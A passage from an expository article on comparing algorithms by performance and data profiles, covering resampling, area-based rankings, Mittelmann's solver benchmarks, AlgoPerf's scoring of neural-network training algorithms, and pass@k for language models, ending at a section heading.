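Eckman and colleagues advise against reusing the same random numbers to evaluate the solutions from every run, even though it might seem fairer. With separate random numbers, the part of the variance in average progress that comes from the fresh simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/(MN). If the runs share random numbers, the same error affects all of them, so adding runs doesn't reduce that part of the variance, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

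One experiment compared four algorithms on 25 versions of an inventory problem, with ten runs each and 100 fresh simulations per solution. A random search that ran only ten simulations on each candidate led at first, but was soon overtaken by ASTRO-DF, a method that adapts the number of simulations as it goes. Subtracting one algorithm's profile from each of the others' gave *difference profiles*, which make the gaps easier to judge. The bands drawn around these profiles showed statistically significant differences.

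Another version of their profile shows the share of problems that an algorithm solves in at least a given percentage of its runs, such as 90%. This version distinguishes S from U in the earlier example, where both ordinary curves are at 50%. S solves half of the problems this reliably, and U solves none.

### Near-duplicates and test set profiles

Near-duplicate problems get extra weight in all of these curves. Fasano and colleagues compared derivative-free algorithms on 145 problems, 36 of which come from a single family called DIXMAAN, which has 12 variants in three sizes each. An algorithm that suits this family can gain up to 25 percentage points on the curve from it.

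Duplicates also make a benchmark look more informative than it is. At a height of 50%, resampling 145 independent problems gives a band of about 8 points on either side. If an algorithm always solved either all 36 DIXMAAN problems or none of them, the correct band would be about 25 points on either side, as for a benchmark of 15 independent problems. That is the worst case, since large and small versions of a function can differ in difficulty. Resampling whole families would give a better estimate. To reduce a family's weight in the curve, researchers can average its results first, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* does with modified versions of the same game.

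Fasano and colleagues propose a *test set profile* to check whether a set of problems is suitable for comparing algorithms. They draw a new set of the same size from the original problems, with replacement, and recalculate each algorithm's quality profile, a curve showing the fraction of problems it solves to within each accuracy. They repeat this 1,000 times and plot the variance of the curve's height at each accuracy. They interpret low variance as a sign that the algorithm is robust and the test set reliable, and high variance as a sign that the result depends on the choice of problems.

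This reading claims too much. If an algorithm solves a fraction Q of n problems at some accuracy, each draw picks a solved problem with probability Q, and the variance is

Q(1 − Q) / n.

A reader could therefore calculate the whole test set profile from the quality profile and the number of problems. With 100 problems, the variance is 0.0025 at a height of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. An algorithm that fails on every problem would therefore look perfectly robust. A benchmark made of 100 copies of one problem would also look perfectly reliable, because each algorithm would solve all of them or none. The plot does show how precisely n *unrelated* problems determine the height of each curve, and that halving n doubles the variance.

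Resampling the difference between two algorithms tells a reader more. If only the first algorithm solves a fraction u of the problems and only the second solves a fraction v, the variance of the difference is

(u + v − (u − v)²) / n.

How much the difference between two curves would change depends on how often only one of the algorithms solves a problem, which the separate curves don't show. Let u be the share of problems that only the first algorithm solves, and v the share that only the second solves. With 100 problems, u = 10% and v = 0, the difference is 10 points and its standard deviation is 3 points. With u = 40% and v = 30%, the difference is still 10 points but its standard deviation is about 8 points, so another sample of similar problems could easily reverse the order.

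### Problems of a different kind

Resampling can only reuse the problems already in the benchmark, and the choice of those problems can change how the algorithms rank. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 control programs with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour, including robot control, navigation and Atari games. The strongest algorithms had similar overall scores, but different ones led in different environments. Subsets of the datasets as large as established benchmarks could give sharply conflicting rankings, so two researchers using different subsets might have reached opposite conclusions.

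D'Oro and colleagues give a more extreme example. They recorded the successful actions of a leading AI model on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks that always start from the same state, and wrote a small script that repeated them without looking at the screen. The script completed 71.1% of the tasks, and the model completed 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen of each app, such a script completed 6.9% and the model 45.7%. More runs on OSWorld or resampling of its tasks could not have revealed this difference between the script and the model.

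## Can the curves name a best algorithm?

A leaderboard needs one score per algorithm. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes that performance profiles are good for a qualitative comparison but don't provide such a score. Readers can identify a best algorithm from ECDFs alone only if one curve dominates all the others. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each part of the curve matters.

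### When all users agree

If algorithm 1's curve is nowhere below algorithm 2's, then algorithm 1 is at least as good on average for every user whose loss grows with runtime. To prove this, let a₁ to aₙ be algorithm 1's runtimes, sorted from shortest to longest, and let b₁ to bₙ be algorithm 2's. Algorithm 2 solves at least k problems within a runtime budget of bₖ. Algorithm 1's curve is at least as high there, so algorithm 1 also solves at least k problems, and aₖ ≤ bₖ. If L(t) is the loss from a runtime t, then L(aₖ) ≤ L(bₖ) for every k, so algorithm 1's average loss can't be larger. The same argument covers unsuccessful runs if a failure is at least as bad as any success.

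If the curves cross, two such users can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose A's curve is higher at a budget s and B's is higher at a budget t. A user who loses 1 whenever a solution arrives after s has an average loss of 1 − F(s), where F is the algorithm's curve, so this user prefers A. A user with the deadline t prefers B. Adding a tiny penalty per evaluation makes both losses grow with every evaluation but changes neither choice. In the ten-problem example, deadlines of 60,000 and 120,000 evaluations lead to this disagreement.

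The proof assumes that a user cares only about runtimes and gives every problem the same weight. Someone who mostly faces problems like problem 10 should prefer B, even if the curves favour A almost everywhere.

### Every area is an average

The area under or above a curve is also an average, and its weights depend on the choice of horizontal axis, so it isn't a neutral way to rank algorithms whose curves cross.

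Each of n results adds a step of height 1/n to the curve. The strip to the left of that step, from zero to the runtime t, has an area of t/n. Together the strips fill the region above the curve, so

area above the curve = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n,

which is the mean runtime. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, each strip has length log t, so the area is the mean of the logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the runtimes. Hansen and colleagues mention this reading of COCO's plots, and they would average runtimes from different functions only after taking logarithms.

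| Horizontal axis | Average | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Arithmetic mean | 120 | 100 |
| Linear, cut off at 500 | Mean with failures counted as 500 | 76.2 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric mean | 35.3 | 99.2 |

B wins on the full linear axis, and A wins on the other two. On a linear axis, A has the smaller area for every cutoff below 738,000 evaluations, and B has the smaller area for every cutoff above it. If any run fails, the experimenter has to set a cutoff, because the area would otherwise be infinite.

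Graham and colleagues offer a way to choose the weights. A user who knows only how likely each deadline is should pick the algorithm with the best chance of finishing in time. That chance is the curve's height averaged over the possible deadlines, weighted by their likelihood. Averaging over a linear axis treats every deadline up to 1,000 as equally likely, and gives A an 88% chance of finishing in time and B a 90% chance. Averaging over a logarithmic axis treats the deadline as equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000, and gives A a 48% chance and B a 33% chance.

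Graham and colleagues scored the parallel solvers of the 2021 SAT Competition with several such preferences, and each gave a different top three. They also compared 972 settings of one solver on 20,118 problems and found that a user who picked the best setting for the wrong preference could get only 63% of the achievable value. Graham and colleagues conclude that there is no objectively best algorithm.

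On a logarithmic axis, the full area above a performance profile ranks algorithms by their geometric mean runtimes, whichever competitors are included, because dividing all results on a problem by the same number doesn't change the order of geometric means. In Gould and Scott's invented example, B beats C by a factor of 1.55 with or without A. But if the axis is cut off, the ranking can depend on the competitors. With a cutoff at a ratio of 4, C has the smaller area when A is included, and B does when A is left out.

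López-Ibáñez and colleagues prove that, for curves that combine many targets, the area under the attainment-based curve is proportional to the average over runs of the area above each run's convergence plot. An experimenter who needs only the area can therefore calculate one number when each run finishes and discard the rest of the data.

### Rules for curves that cross

*Ranking empirical cumulative distribution functions using stochastic and pareto dominance* (2018) proposes checking first for ordinary (first-order) dominance, then using *second-order dominance* if the curves cross. In one standard form for runtimes, the second-order test compares the area above each curve to the right of a budget x. This area is the average amount by which runtimes exceed x, counting runtimes of x or less as zero. An algorithm passes if its area is no larger than its competitor's for every x.

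Users for whom each extra evaluation is at least as bad as the one before will then agree, because their loss is a sum of penalties that each start at some x and grow at a constant rate. In the ten-problem example, B meets the condition. At x = 0 its area is 100 and A's is 120, at x = 120 its area is zero and A's is 81.8, and it stays smaller in between. B is therefore the better algorithm under this rule, although A is faster on nine problems. A user with a deadline of 60 should still choose A. The agreement doesn't cover that user, whose loss jumps at the deadline and then stops growing.

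Second-order dominance can also fail to rank two algorithms. If A had needed 700 on problem 10 instead of 938, it would have had the smaller area at x = 0 and the larger one at x = 120. The 2018 paper's other method treats each curve as a trade-off between a high success rate and few evaluations, and scores it with an indicator from multi-objective optimisation. The indicator always produces a number, but it again depends on a choice of weights.

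Other researchers prefer to keep the disagreement visible. *Comparing two samples through stochastic dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) measures how far one curve dominates another and adds a plot for comparing the two samples. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, on several measures of quality at once. One classifier ranks above another only if every admissible way of valuing the results gives it at least as high an average.

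A valuation is admissible if it is consistent with what the user knows. The user may know, for example, that more accuracy is better, or that a gain of 0.2 on some measure is worth more than a gain of 0.1. Each such fact rules out some valuations, so the remaining ones are more likely to rank a pair of algorithms the same way. A further parameter sets the smallest difference in value that counts, and raising it ranks more pairs. A pair stays unranked if the remaining valuations still order it differently. Jansen and colleagues consider this partial ranking better than an aggregate, which produces a complete ranking even when the evidence doesn't support one. They also provide a permutation test, since a new sample of datasets could change the order.

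### Tuning an algorithm to its own curve

If the area under a curve is used as a score, developers can tune an algorithm to raise it. *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* does this with BFO, a derivative-free optimiser. It tunes six of BFO's parameters on 55 small problems, trying at most 200 combinations. One version of the tuning maximised the area under the data profile up to 2,000 units of n + 1 evaluations, and another maximised the gain in area under the performance profile between ratios of 1 and 20.

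Each version came first on the kind of plot the developers had tuned it for, so a reader who saw only one plot would have picked the version tuned for it. The paper reports no results on other problems, so the curves don't show how much of the gain would carry over to them.

The effect of tuning also depended on the range of budgets. Tuning on budgets up to 300 units improved the early part of the curve, as intended. Tuning on budgets of 1,500 to 2,000 units was meant to make BFO solve more problems eventually, but it didn't. The search for good parameters is approximate and can stop at a poor combination. The paper fixed every target before tuning began, so tuning couldn't raise BFO's score by changing the targets.

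### Mittelmann's case for the geometric mean

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has published comparisons of optimisation software since the 1990s, and developers use them in advertising. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, tells readers plainly that the site does not use performance profiles. It reports the *shifted geometric mean*,

[(t₁ + s)(t₂ + s) … (t_N + s)]^(1/N) − s,

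where t₁ to t_N are a solver's times on N problems and the shift s is typically 10 seconds.

Gould and Scott objected to performance profiles because a single plot of several solvers can mislead readers about those below the leader. Mittelmann (2026) states in the March talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* that a proper comparison of N solvers requires N − 1 plots, and adds that commercial developers themselves use the shifted geometric mean.

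The shift keeps very short times from counting too much. Take two solvers and two problems:

| | Solver 1 | Solver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (seconds) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard problem (seconds) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 14.1 |
| Shifted geometric mean, s = 10 | 91.0 | 38.1 |

Without the shift, solver 1 wins because it is ten times faster on the easy problem and only five times slower on the hard one, even though it saves less than a second on the easy problem and takes 800 seconds longer on the hard one. The easy problem has little effect on the result once the shift is applied.

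This score is also an area when the axis shows log(t + s). With s = 0 it is the geometric mean, and as s grows it approaches the arithmetic mean. In the ten-problem example, A has the better score for shifts up to about 1.3 million evaluations, and B has the better score for larger shifts. Choosing a shift of 10 seconds is therefore a judgement about which delays matter to users, and it is reasonable for problems that take minutes or hours.

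Without performance profiles, the ranking doesn't depend on which solvers take part, but a runtime ECDF with common targets has the same advantage and shows the whole range of budgets. The mean also needs a value for failures, though the choice of value matters less than in an arithmetic mean. Counting each failure as ten times the limit instead of the limit multiplies the score by about 1.26 if a solver fails on 10% of the problems, and by about 2.2 if it fails on 35%. Mittelmann helpfully prints the number of problems solved next to each mean.

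The benchmarks also show that a ranking depends on the choice of problems, whatever formula is used to compute it. In 2018 the company Gurobi announced that its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than XPRESS, and attributed the result to Mittelmann. It had used 99 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) reproduces the retraction, in which the company admits that it selected the 99 itself and that the selection was unfair. The makers of CPLEX and XPRESS then had their results removed from the benchmarks. Gurobi left in August 2024 and MindOpt that December, so the current tables don't show which commercial solver is fastest. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small and the benchmarks lacked the resources to check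 for over-tuned solvers.

Mittelmann has tried to detect such tuning, in one check by keeping 16 of 65 linear problems secret. On one task, the solver OptVerse took 1.45 times as long as the leader on the 49 public problems, but 1.76 times as long on all 65. MOSEK's ratio also rose, from 5.95 to 7.49, while SoPlex's fell from 116 to 94, so the secret problems may just suit some solvers better than others.

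A second check is to reorder the rows and columns of the MIPLIB problems, which leaves them mathematically unchanged. In a 2025 test, OptVerse had a mean of 117 seconds and COPT 133, and each solved 218 problems. After a new random reordering, COPT's mean was 101 seconds and OptVerse's 173, and OptVerse solved eight fewer. This would be consistent with OptVerse having been fitted to the old ordering, but software updates could also have contributed.

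### Identical curves, different problems

An ECDF doesn't show which problems an algorithm solved, however the weights are chosen. If two algorithms' curves stand at 60% and 50%, the second may solve only problems that the first also solves, or it may solve every problem that the first misses. The share solved by at least one of them could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Mittelmann's 2026 talk contains a real case. It lists the results of four linear solvers on 12 very large problems, some with more than 200 million variables, run on a graphics processor:

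| Solver | Solved | Solved by no other |
|---|---|---|
| cuPDLPx | 8 | 0 |
| cuOpt | 6 | 0 |
| COPT | 5 | 2 |
| HPR-LP | 5 | 1 |

COPT's and HPR-LP's curves end at the same height because each solves five problems, but they have only one of those in common. Together they solve nine, and all four solvers together solve 11. cuPDLPx's curve ends highest, yet the other three solvers would still solve all 11 problems without it. The same is true of cuOpt, but not of COPT or HPR-LP.

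### Models that averages overlook

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of specialist in machine learning. They studied TabArena, a benchmark that uses 51 datasets to compare 27 models for predicting values in tables. On each dataset, they found the model with the lowest average error and tested whether it was significantly better than each of the others. If so, they called it *irreplaceable* on that dataset. Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset.

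Coming first on some datasets does little to raise a model's place on the leaderboard. Tschalzev and colleagues added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, and it ranked first by Elo, the leaderboard's main score, which is based on pairwise wins. By always coming sixth among 28 models, it beat 22 of its 27 rivals on every dataset, a win rate of 81%. Another imaginary model came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the five leaderboard scores.

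A model can rank first overall without often being the best on individual datasets. RealMLP ranked first when TabArena appeared, but it matched the best model on only two datasets, and on every dataset some other model did at least as well. Its strength was that it rarely did badly. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA each beat every other model on some datasets but did poorly on many others.

An ECDF of each model's error relative to the best would distinguish the two imaginary models, since one curve would start at zero and the other above 50%. It still wouldn't show which datasets the specialist wins on. Irreplaceability also has a weakness, because it depends on which other models are included. If someone adds a near-copy of a specialist, neither is irreplaceable. Tschalzev and colleagues want the score to expose such copies, but it also penalises the original. They also acknowledge that a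 test may find no difference because it has too little data.

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026), a benchmark for models that analyse DNA sequences, tested 40 models on 100 tasks in 13 categories, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six models lead at least one category, and none leads more than four. Enformer is a specialist that leads three categories but ranks only in the middle overall.

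| Category | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Binding of regulatory proteins | Enformer, 0.698 | Omni-DNA-1B, 0.647 |
| Long non-coding RNA | LucaOne, 0.508 | GENERator-3B, 0.453 |
| Mouse enhancers | Omni-DNA-1B, 0.675 | Enformer, 0.674 |
| Species classification | GenomeOcean-4B, 0.762 | GENERator-3B, 0.761 |

The last two leads are too small to matter, so counting category wins would exaggerate the differences, but the first two are large enough to guide a choice. Ledneva and colleagues link Enformer's strength to its training on measurements of gene regulation, which a user can know about before choosing a model. The best model also depends on the amount of training data. With only ten examples per class, it changes in 8 of the 13 categories.

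### Using more than one algorithm

For two algorithms, a scatter plot with one point per problem shows which is faster on each problem, which their ECDFs do not. Points far from the diagonal on both sides mean that each algorithm is much faster on some problems. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* plots the ratio of running times on every problem for each pair of solvers. It also calculates a "virtual best" solver, which takes the fastest result on each problem, much like COCO's "best 2009" curve. For larger groups of algorithms, a coloured table of problems against algorithms can show the differences on each problem.

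If the algorithms complement each other, a user may not need to choose one. For A and B in the ten-problem example, the virtual best has a mean of 38.2 thousand evaluations, but reaching it means knowing in advance to use B on problem 10. The user can instead alternate between the two, one evaluation each, until either succeeds. Each problem then takes twice the shorter runtime, which gives a mean of 76.4, better than A's 120 or B's 100. If both algorithms were fast on the same problems, alternating would only waste evaluations.

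The combination is also an algorithm and has its own curve. It reaches 90% at a budget of 120 and 100% at 240, while A reaches 90% at 60 and B reaches 100% at 120. It therefore suits a user who is worried about A's slow run and doesn't have the budget to start every problem with B, but A alone is still the better choice for a user with a deadline of 60.

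## How are neural-network training algorithms ranked with performance profiles?

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by MLCommons, ranks algorithms for training neural networks by the area under their performance profiles. These algorithms adjust a network's parameters step by step until its predictions are accurate enough, which can take most of a day even on a powerful machine. The benchmark has only eight or nine problems because each run takes so much computing, so a single failure can change the ranking.

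### Fixed models, data and hardware

AlgoPerf calls its problems *workloads*. Each fixes a dataset, a network and a target accuracy, and every final run uses the same type of machine. Entrants can change only the training algorithm. Each run's result is the time the network takes to reach the target on data it was not trained on.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes how the organisers chose the targets. On each workload, they tried 200 settings for each of four popular algorithms, using three quarters of the time entrants would get. They then ran the best setting 20 more times and took the median result as the target. The best setting therefore missed the target in about half of those repeats, though entrants have more time to reach it.

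The organisers measure time in seconds because entrants can decide what a training step involves, so an algorithm could lower its step count by doing more work in each step.

The benchmark has two tracks because most training algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that someone has to choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. In the track with outside tuning, entrants supply a range or list of settings, and the organisers try several on every workload. In the self-tuning track, an algorithm must use the same settings on every workload or find better ones during the timed run.

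### From repeated runs to a score

The first competition calculated scores as follows:

1. With tuning, the organisers tried five settings on a workload and kept the fastest time. Without tuning, they made one run.
2. They did this five times with different random seeds and took the median. Times of 8, 9 and 10 hours and two failures give a median of 10 hours. With three failures, the workload counts as unsolved.
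3. They calculated each algorithm's performance ratio r from these medians.
4. They drew the performance profile and divided the area under it between ratios of 1 and 4 by 3, so that an algorithm that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

A workload with ratio r raises the curve from r onwards, so the score is simply the average over all workloads of

(4 − r) / 3,

with zero for a failure or a ratio above 4. An algorithm gets full credit for the fastest time, two thirds for taking twice as long and one third for taking three times as long.

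The two best entries in the first self-tuning competition show how this works. The times are fractions of the budget in the other track:

| Workload | Time, Schedule-Free AdamW | Time, baseline | Credit, Schedule-Free AdamW | Credit, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising clicks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MRI scans | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | failed | failed | 0 | 0 |
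| Images, ViT | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Molecules | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Translation | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | | **0.85** | **0.82** |

With eight workloads, each one moves a curve by 12.5 percentage points. With nine, as in 2026, each moves it by about 11. The gap of 0.03 between these two scores is only about a quarter of the 0.125 that one of eight workloads can contribute.

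The upper limit of 4 is a judgement. The organisers argue that people will use a specialised algorithm for a problem if it is four times faster there than every general one. Other limits left the ranking of most entries unchanged.

### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first competition, which compared eleven algorithms with tuning and six without, including a baseline in each track. Scoring them took 3,850 runs with tuning and 420 without. Together, the runs would take about 49,240 hours, or more than five years, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

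Distributed Shampoo won the track with tuning, scoring 0.78. Common algorithms such as AdamW scale the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Distributed Shampoo also accounts for how parameters interact. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71, and the baseline came sixth with 0.57. Another version of Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track with 0.85. AdamW normally needs a schedule that reduces the learning rate towards a planned end of training, but the schedule-free version averages successive parameter values instead. Both winners solved seven of the eight workloads.

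Distributed Shampoo won more by being consistently close to the fastest time than by being fastest. It was fastest on only two workloads, so its curve starts at 25%. It was within 20% of the fastest time on five workloads and within 2.5 times on seven, so the curve rises to about 63% at a ratio of 1.2 and 88% at 2.5.

MLCommons announced that training was 28% and 8% faster than the baselines. These averages count a failure as the full budget. CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average speed-up in the track with tuning, 24%, but it earned a valid time on only four workloads and ranked eighth by score. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that an average speed-up penalises failures too weakly, and recommend keeping the performance profiles because they gave more detailed and robust results.

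To check the rankings, they removed each workload in turn and recalculated the scores. The self-tuning winner stayed first every time, and Distributed Shampoo stayed first in seven of eight cases. Without the molecule workload, Schedule-Free AdamW led by 0.81 to 0.77. Lower places were less stable. Generalized Adam, the only entry to solve the ResNet-50 workload, was third overall but sixth without that workload.

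### An eighth-place entry that decided first place

The molecule workload matters because of a rule about modified workloads. The organisers also tested slightly modified versions of six workloads, to discourage algorithms that suit only the known ones. An entrant's time on an original workload counted only if the entrant also solved the modified version within four times the fastest entrant's time.

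CASPR Adaptive solved the modified molecule workload in 12% of the budget, so the limit for everyone else was four times that, or 48%. Schedule-Free AdamW needed 61% and lost its credit for the original workload. If CASPR Adaptive had not entered, the limit would have been four times Distributed Shampoo's 19%, or 76%, and Schedule-Free AdamW's result would have counted. Recalculating the scores from the published times without CASPR Adaptive gives about 0.81 for Schedule-Free AdamW and 0.80 for Distributed Shampoo, which reverses first and second place.

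The modified workloads made this effect larger, but the choice of entrants can change the order even without them, as in Gould and Scott's examples. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) used AlgoPerf to test algorithms that set their own learning rates. They then added the competition times of Schedule-Free AdamW to the comparison. The score of one version of the Mechanic algorithm fell from 0.469 to 0.409, which put it behind two others that it had led, although nobody had rerun any of them. It lost most on the MRI workload, where Schedule-Free AdamW's fast time raised Mechanic's ratio from about 1.5 to 2.6. The times came from different hardware, so the new scores are approximate. Because scores depend on the entrants, the AlgoPerf organisers plan to measure yearly progress with the geometric mean of the raw times.

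### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new self-tuning round with 13 entries, newer hardware and a ninth workload, language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57.

| Entry | Score | Targets reached | Rank by seconds | Rank by steps | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
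| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 0.57 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.52 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v1 (PyTorch) | 0.47 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| NadamW baseline (JAX) | 0.45 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 0.44 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.42 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.28 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
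| DiLoCo (JAX) | 0.13 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

PyTorch and JAX are software frameworks for neural networks. According to the text, the JAX version of the winner solved six workloads, but according to the table of times, the PyTorch version solved six and the JAX version solved five.

The two versions share their main settings, yet they finished first and fifth and had only three solved workloads in common. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to speed differences between the frameworks. A step on DeepSpeech was about five times faster in PyTorch, while a step on ViT was about 1.7 times faster in JAX. The leaderboard therefore ranks implementations, and a difference of several places may have little to do with the algorithms.

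The second-place entry's name is also misleading. AdEMAMix is AdamW with an additional, slower-moving average of past gradients. This entry was set to phase in the additional average over 500,000 steps, but training ended long before that, so it behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that used the method as intended came twelfth.

Similar scores can also belong to very different curves. Muon, in its PyTorch version, scored 0.42, and the first JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.41. Between ratios of 1.5 and 3, Muon's curve stays at 44%, while Schedule-Free AdamW's rises from 22% to 56%. Muon is the better choice for someone who wants speed and can switch algorithms after a failure, but Schedule-Free AdamW solves more workloads.

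### Seconds or steps

Muon evens out the size of each update to a parameter matrix across directions, which takes extra computation in every step. In the 2026 results, counting steps instead of seconds moves each version of Muon up only one place and the top four stay the same. This is a smaller effect than might be expected, since counting steps ignores the extra computation.

This comparison probably understates the effect of counting steps instead of seconds. Every run still had to finish within its time limit, so counting steps could change the ratios on solved workloads but couldn't turn a failure into a success. The 2023 tests of standard algorithms lifted that limit for SAM, an algorithm with slow steps, by letting it run for as many steps as the others. SAM scored 0.73 by steps and 0.12 by seconds. This gap may overstate the effect, because SAM's learning-rate schedule suited the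 longer runs.

Better programming can make slow steps faster. Distributed Shampoo also had slow steps in the 2023 tests, but won the first competition on time with an implementation designed for speed. For Muon, Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much the implementation mattered by changing one thing at a time:

| Version of Muon | Score |
|---|---|
| JAX | 0.285 |
| PyTorch, same settings | 0.297 |
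| Extra computation shared among the processors | 0.314 |
| Better hyperparameters as well | 0.423 |
| Better hyperparameters, but no sharing | 0.383 |

Sharing the work helped, but the choice of hyperparameters mattered more. Even in a self-tuning track, results depend heavily on how well entrants chose their settings beforehand.

### Near misses and easier targets

An algorithm that just misses a target gets the same score on that workload as one that learns nothing. In the first competition, Distributed Shampoo, the baseline, and one other entry each reached the ResNet-50 target at least once in five attempts, but not the required three times. Generalized Adam was the only entry to succeed, with 3% of the budget left, and received full credit. A rival that needed 5% more time than Generalized Adam would have received about 98% of the credit with a larger budget, but would receive none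 under the actual rules.

The organisers set this target using gradient descent with momentum, an older method, which achieved a median error of 22.57%. This may have made the target harder for many entrants, because the best of 200 settings for NadamW, the algorithm behind the baseline and several entries, reached only 22.70%. Generalized Adam could switch to gradient descent with momentum, which may explain its success. No entry solved this workload in 2026, so it lowered every score without helping to distinguish the algorithms.

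Performance profiles stop being useful when almost every algorithm fails to reach its targets. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested algorithms that set their own learning rates. With the published default settings, only one algorithm reached any target, and only on one workload. They therefore compared the best accuracy each algorithm achieved, and returned to performance profiles only after finding better settings.

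Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how much near misses mattered for the 2026 entries by making every target easier by the same percentage. A 10% relaxation, for example, raises a target error of 20% to 22%. The PyTorch version of Muon rose from sixth place to fourth at 10% and to first at 12%. AdEMAMix, used as intended, rose from twelfth to second at 10% because it reached seven targets instead of three. The winner under the original targets dropped to third. The top four scores at 10% lie between 0.60 and 0.69, a range smaller than the amount one workload can add to a score, so their order means little.

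The same percentage makes some targets much easier than others, so these results don't show that Muon or AdEMAMix is the best algorithm. At 10%, the baseline reaches the target in about 75% of its original time on language modelling, but in only 5% on advertising clicks. Twelve of the 13 entries reach the advertising target after about 3% of the budget, so that workload hardly separates them any more. Using several targets for each workload, as COCO does, would give partial credit for near misses without making the ranking depend on one percentage. The organisers would still have to choose a suitable range of targets for each workload.

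## What do the curves show about language models given many attempts?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore often measure the budget in attempts, and call the fraction of problems solved within k attempts *pass@k*. Others measure it in hours, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or dollars. Both the size of the budget and its unit can change which model looks best.

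### From attempts to pass@k

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. If the runtime is the number of attempts needed for the first success, pass@k plotted against k is the expected ECDF of the runtimes.

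Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Making only k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they made 200. If c of n recorded attempts succeed, their estimate for that problem is

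1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts, four successes and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs and 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/45, or 67%.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.4 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%, the same figure that COCO's simulated restarts gave for four successes in ten runs. This estimate is too low on average because it can count the same failed attempt twice, and the second copy adds no chance of success.

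Neither method can detect very small success rates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a problem with no recorded successes gets an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, although its true success rate may be above zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

The curve also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A curve drawn at a single temperature therefore understates what the model can achieve at some values of k.

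### Three models with the same average

Suppose three models each solve 50% of problems on the first attempt, on average. The *all-or-nothing* model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The *coin-flip* model solves every problem with probability 0.5. The *mixed* model has success probabilities p spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. For the mixed model, the probability that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, averages 1/(k + 1), so pass@k is k/(k + 1).

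| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Mixed | 50% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

For a user who can check answers, a second attempt would help a great deal with the coin-flip model but not at all with the all-or-nothing model. The single-attempt average does not show this difference.

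### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

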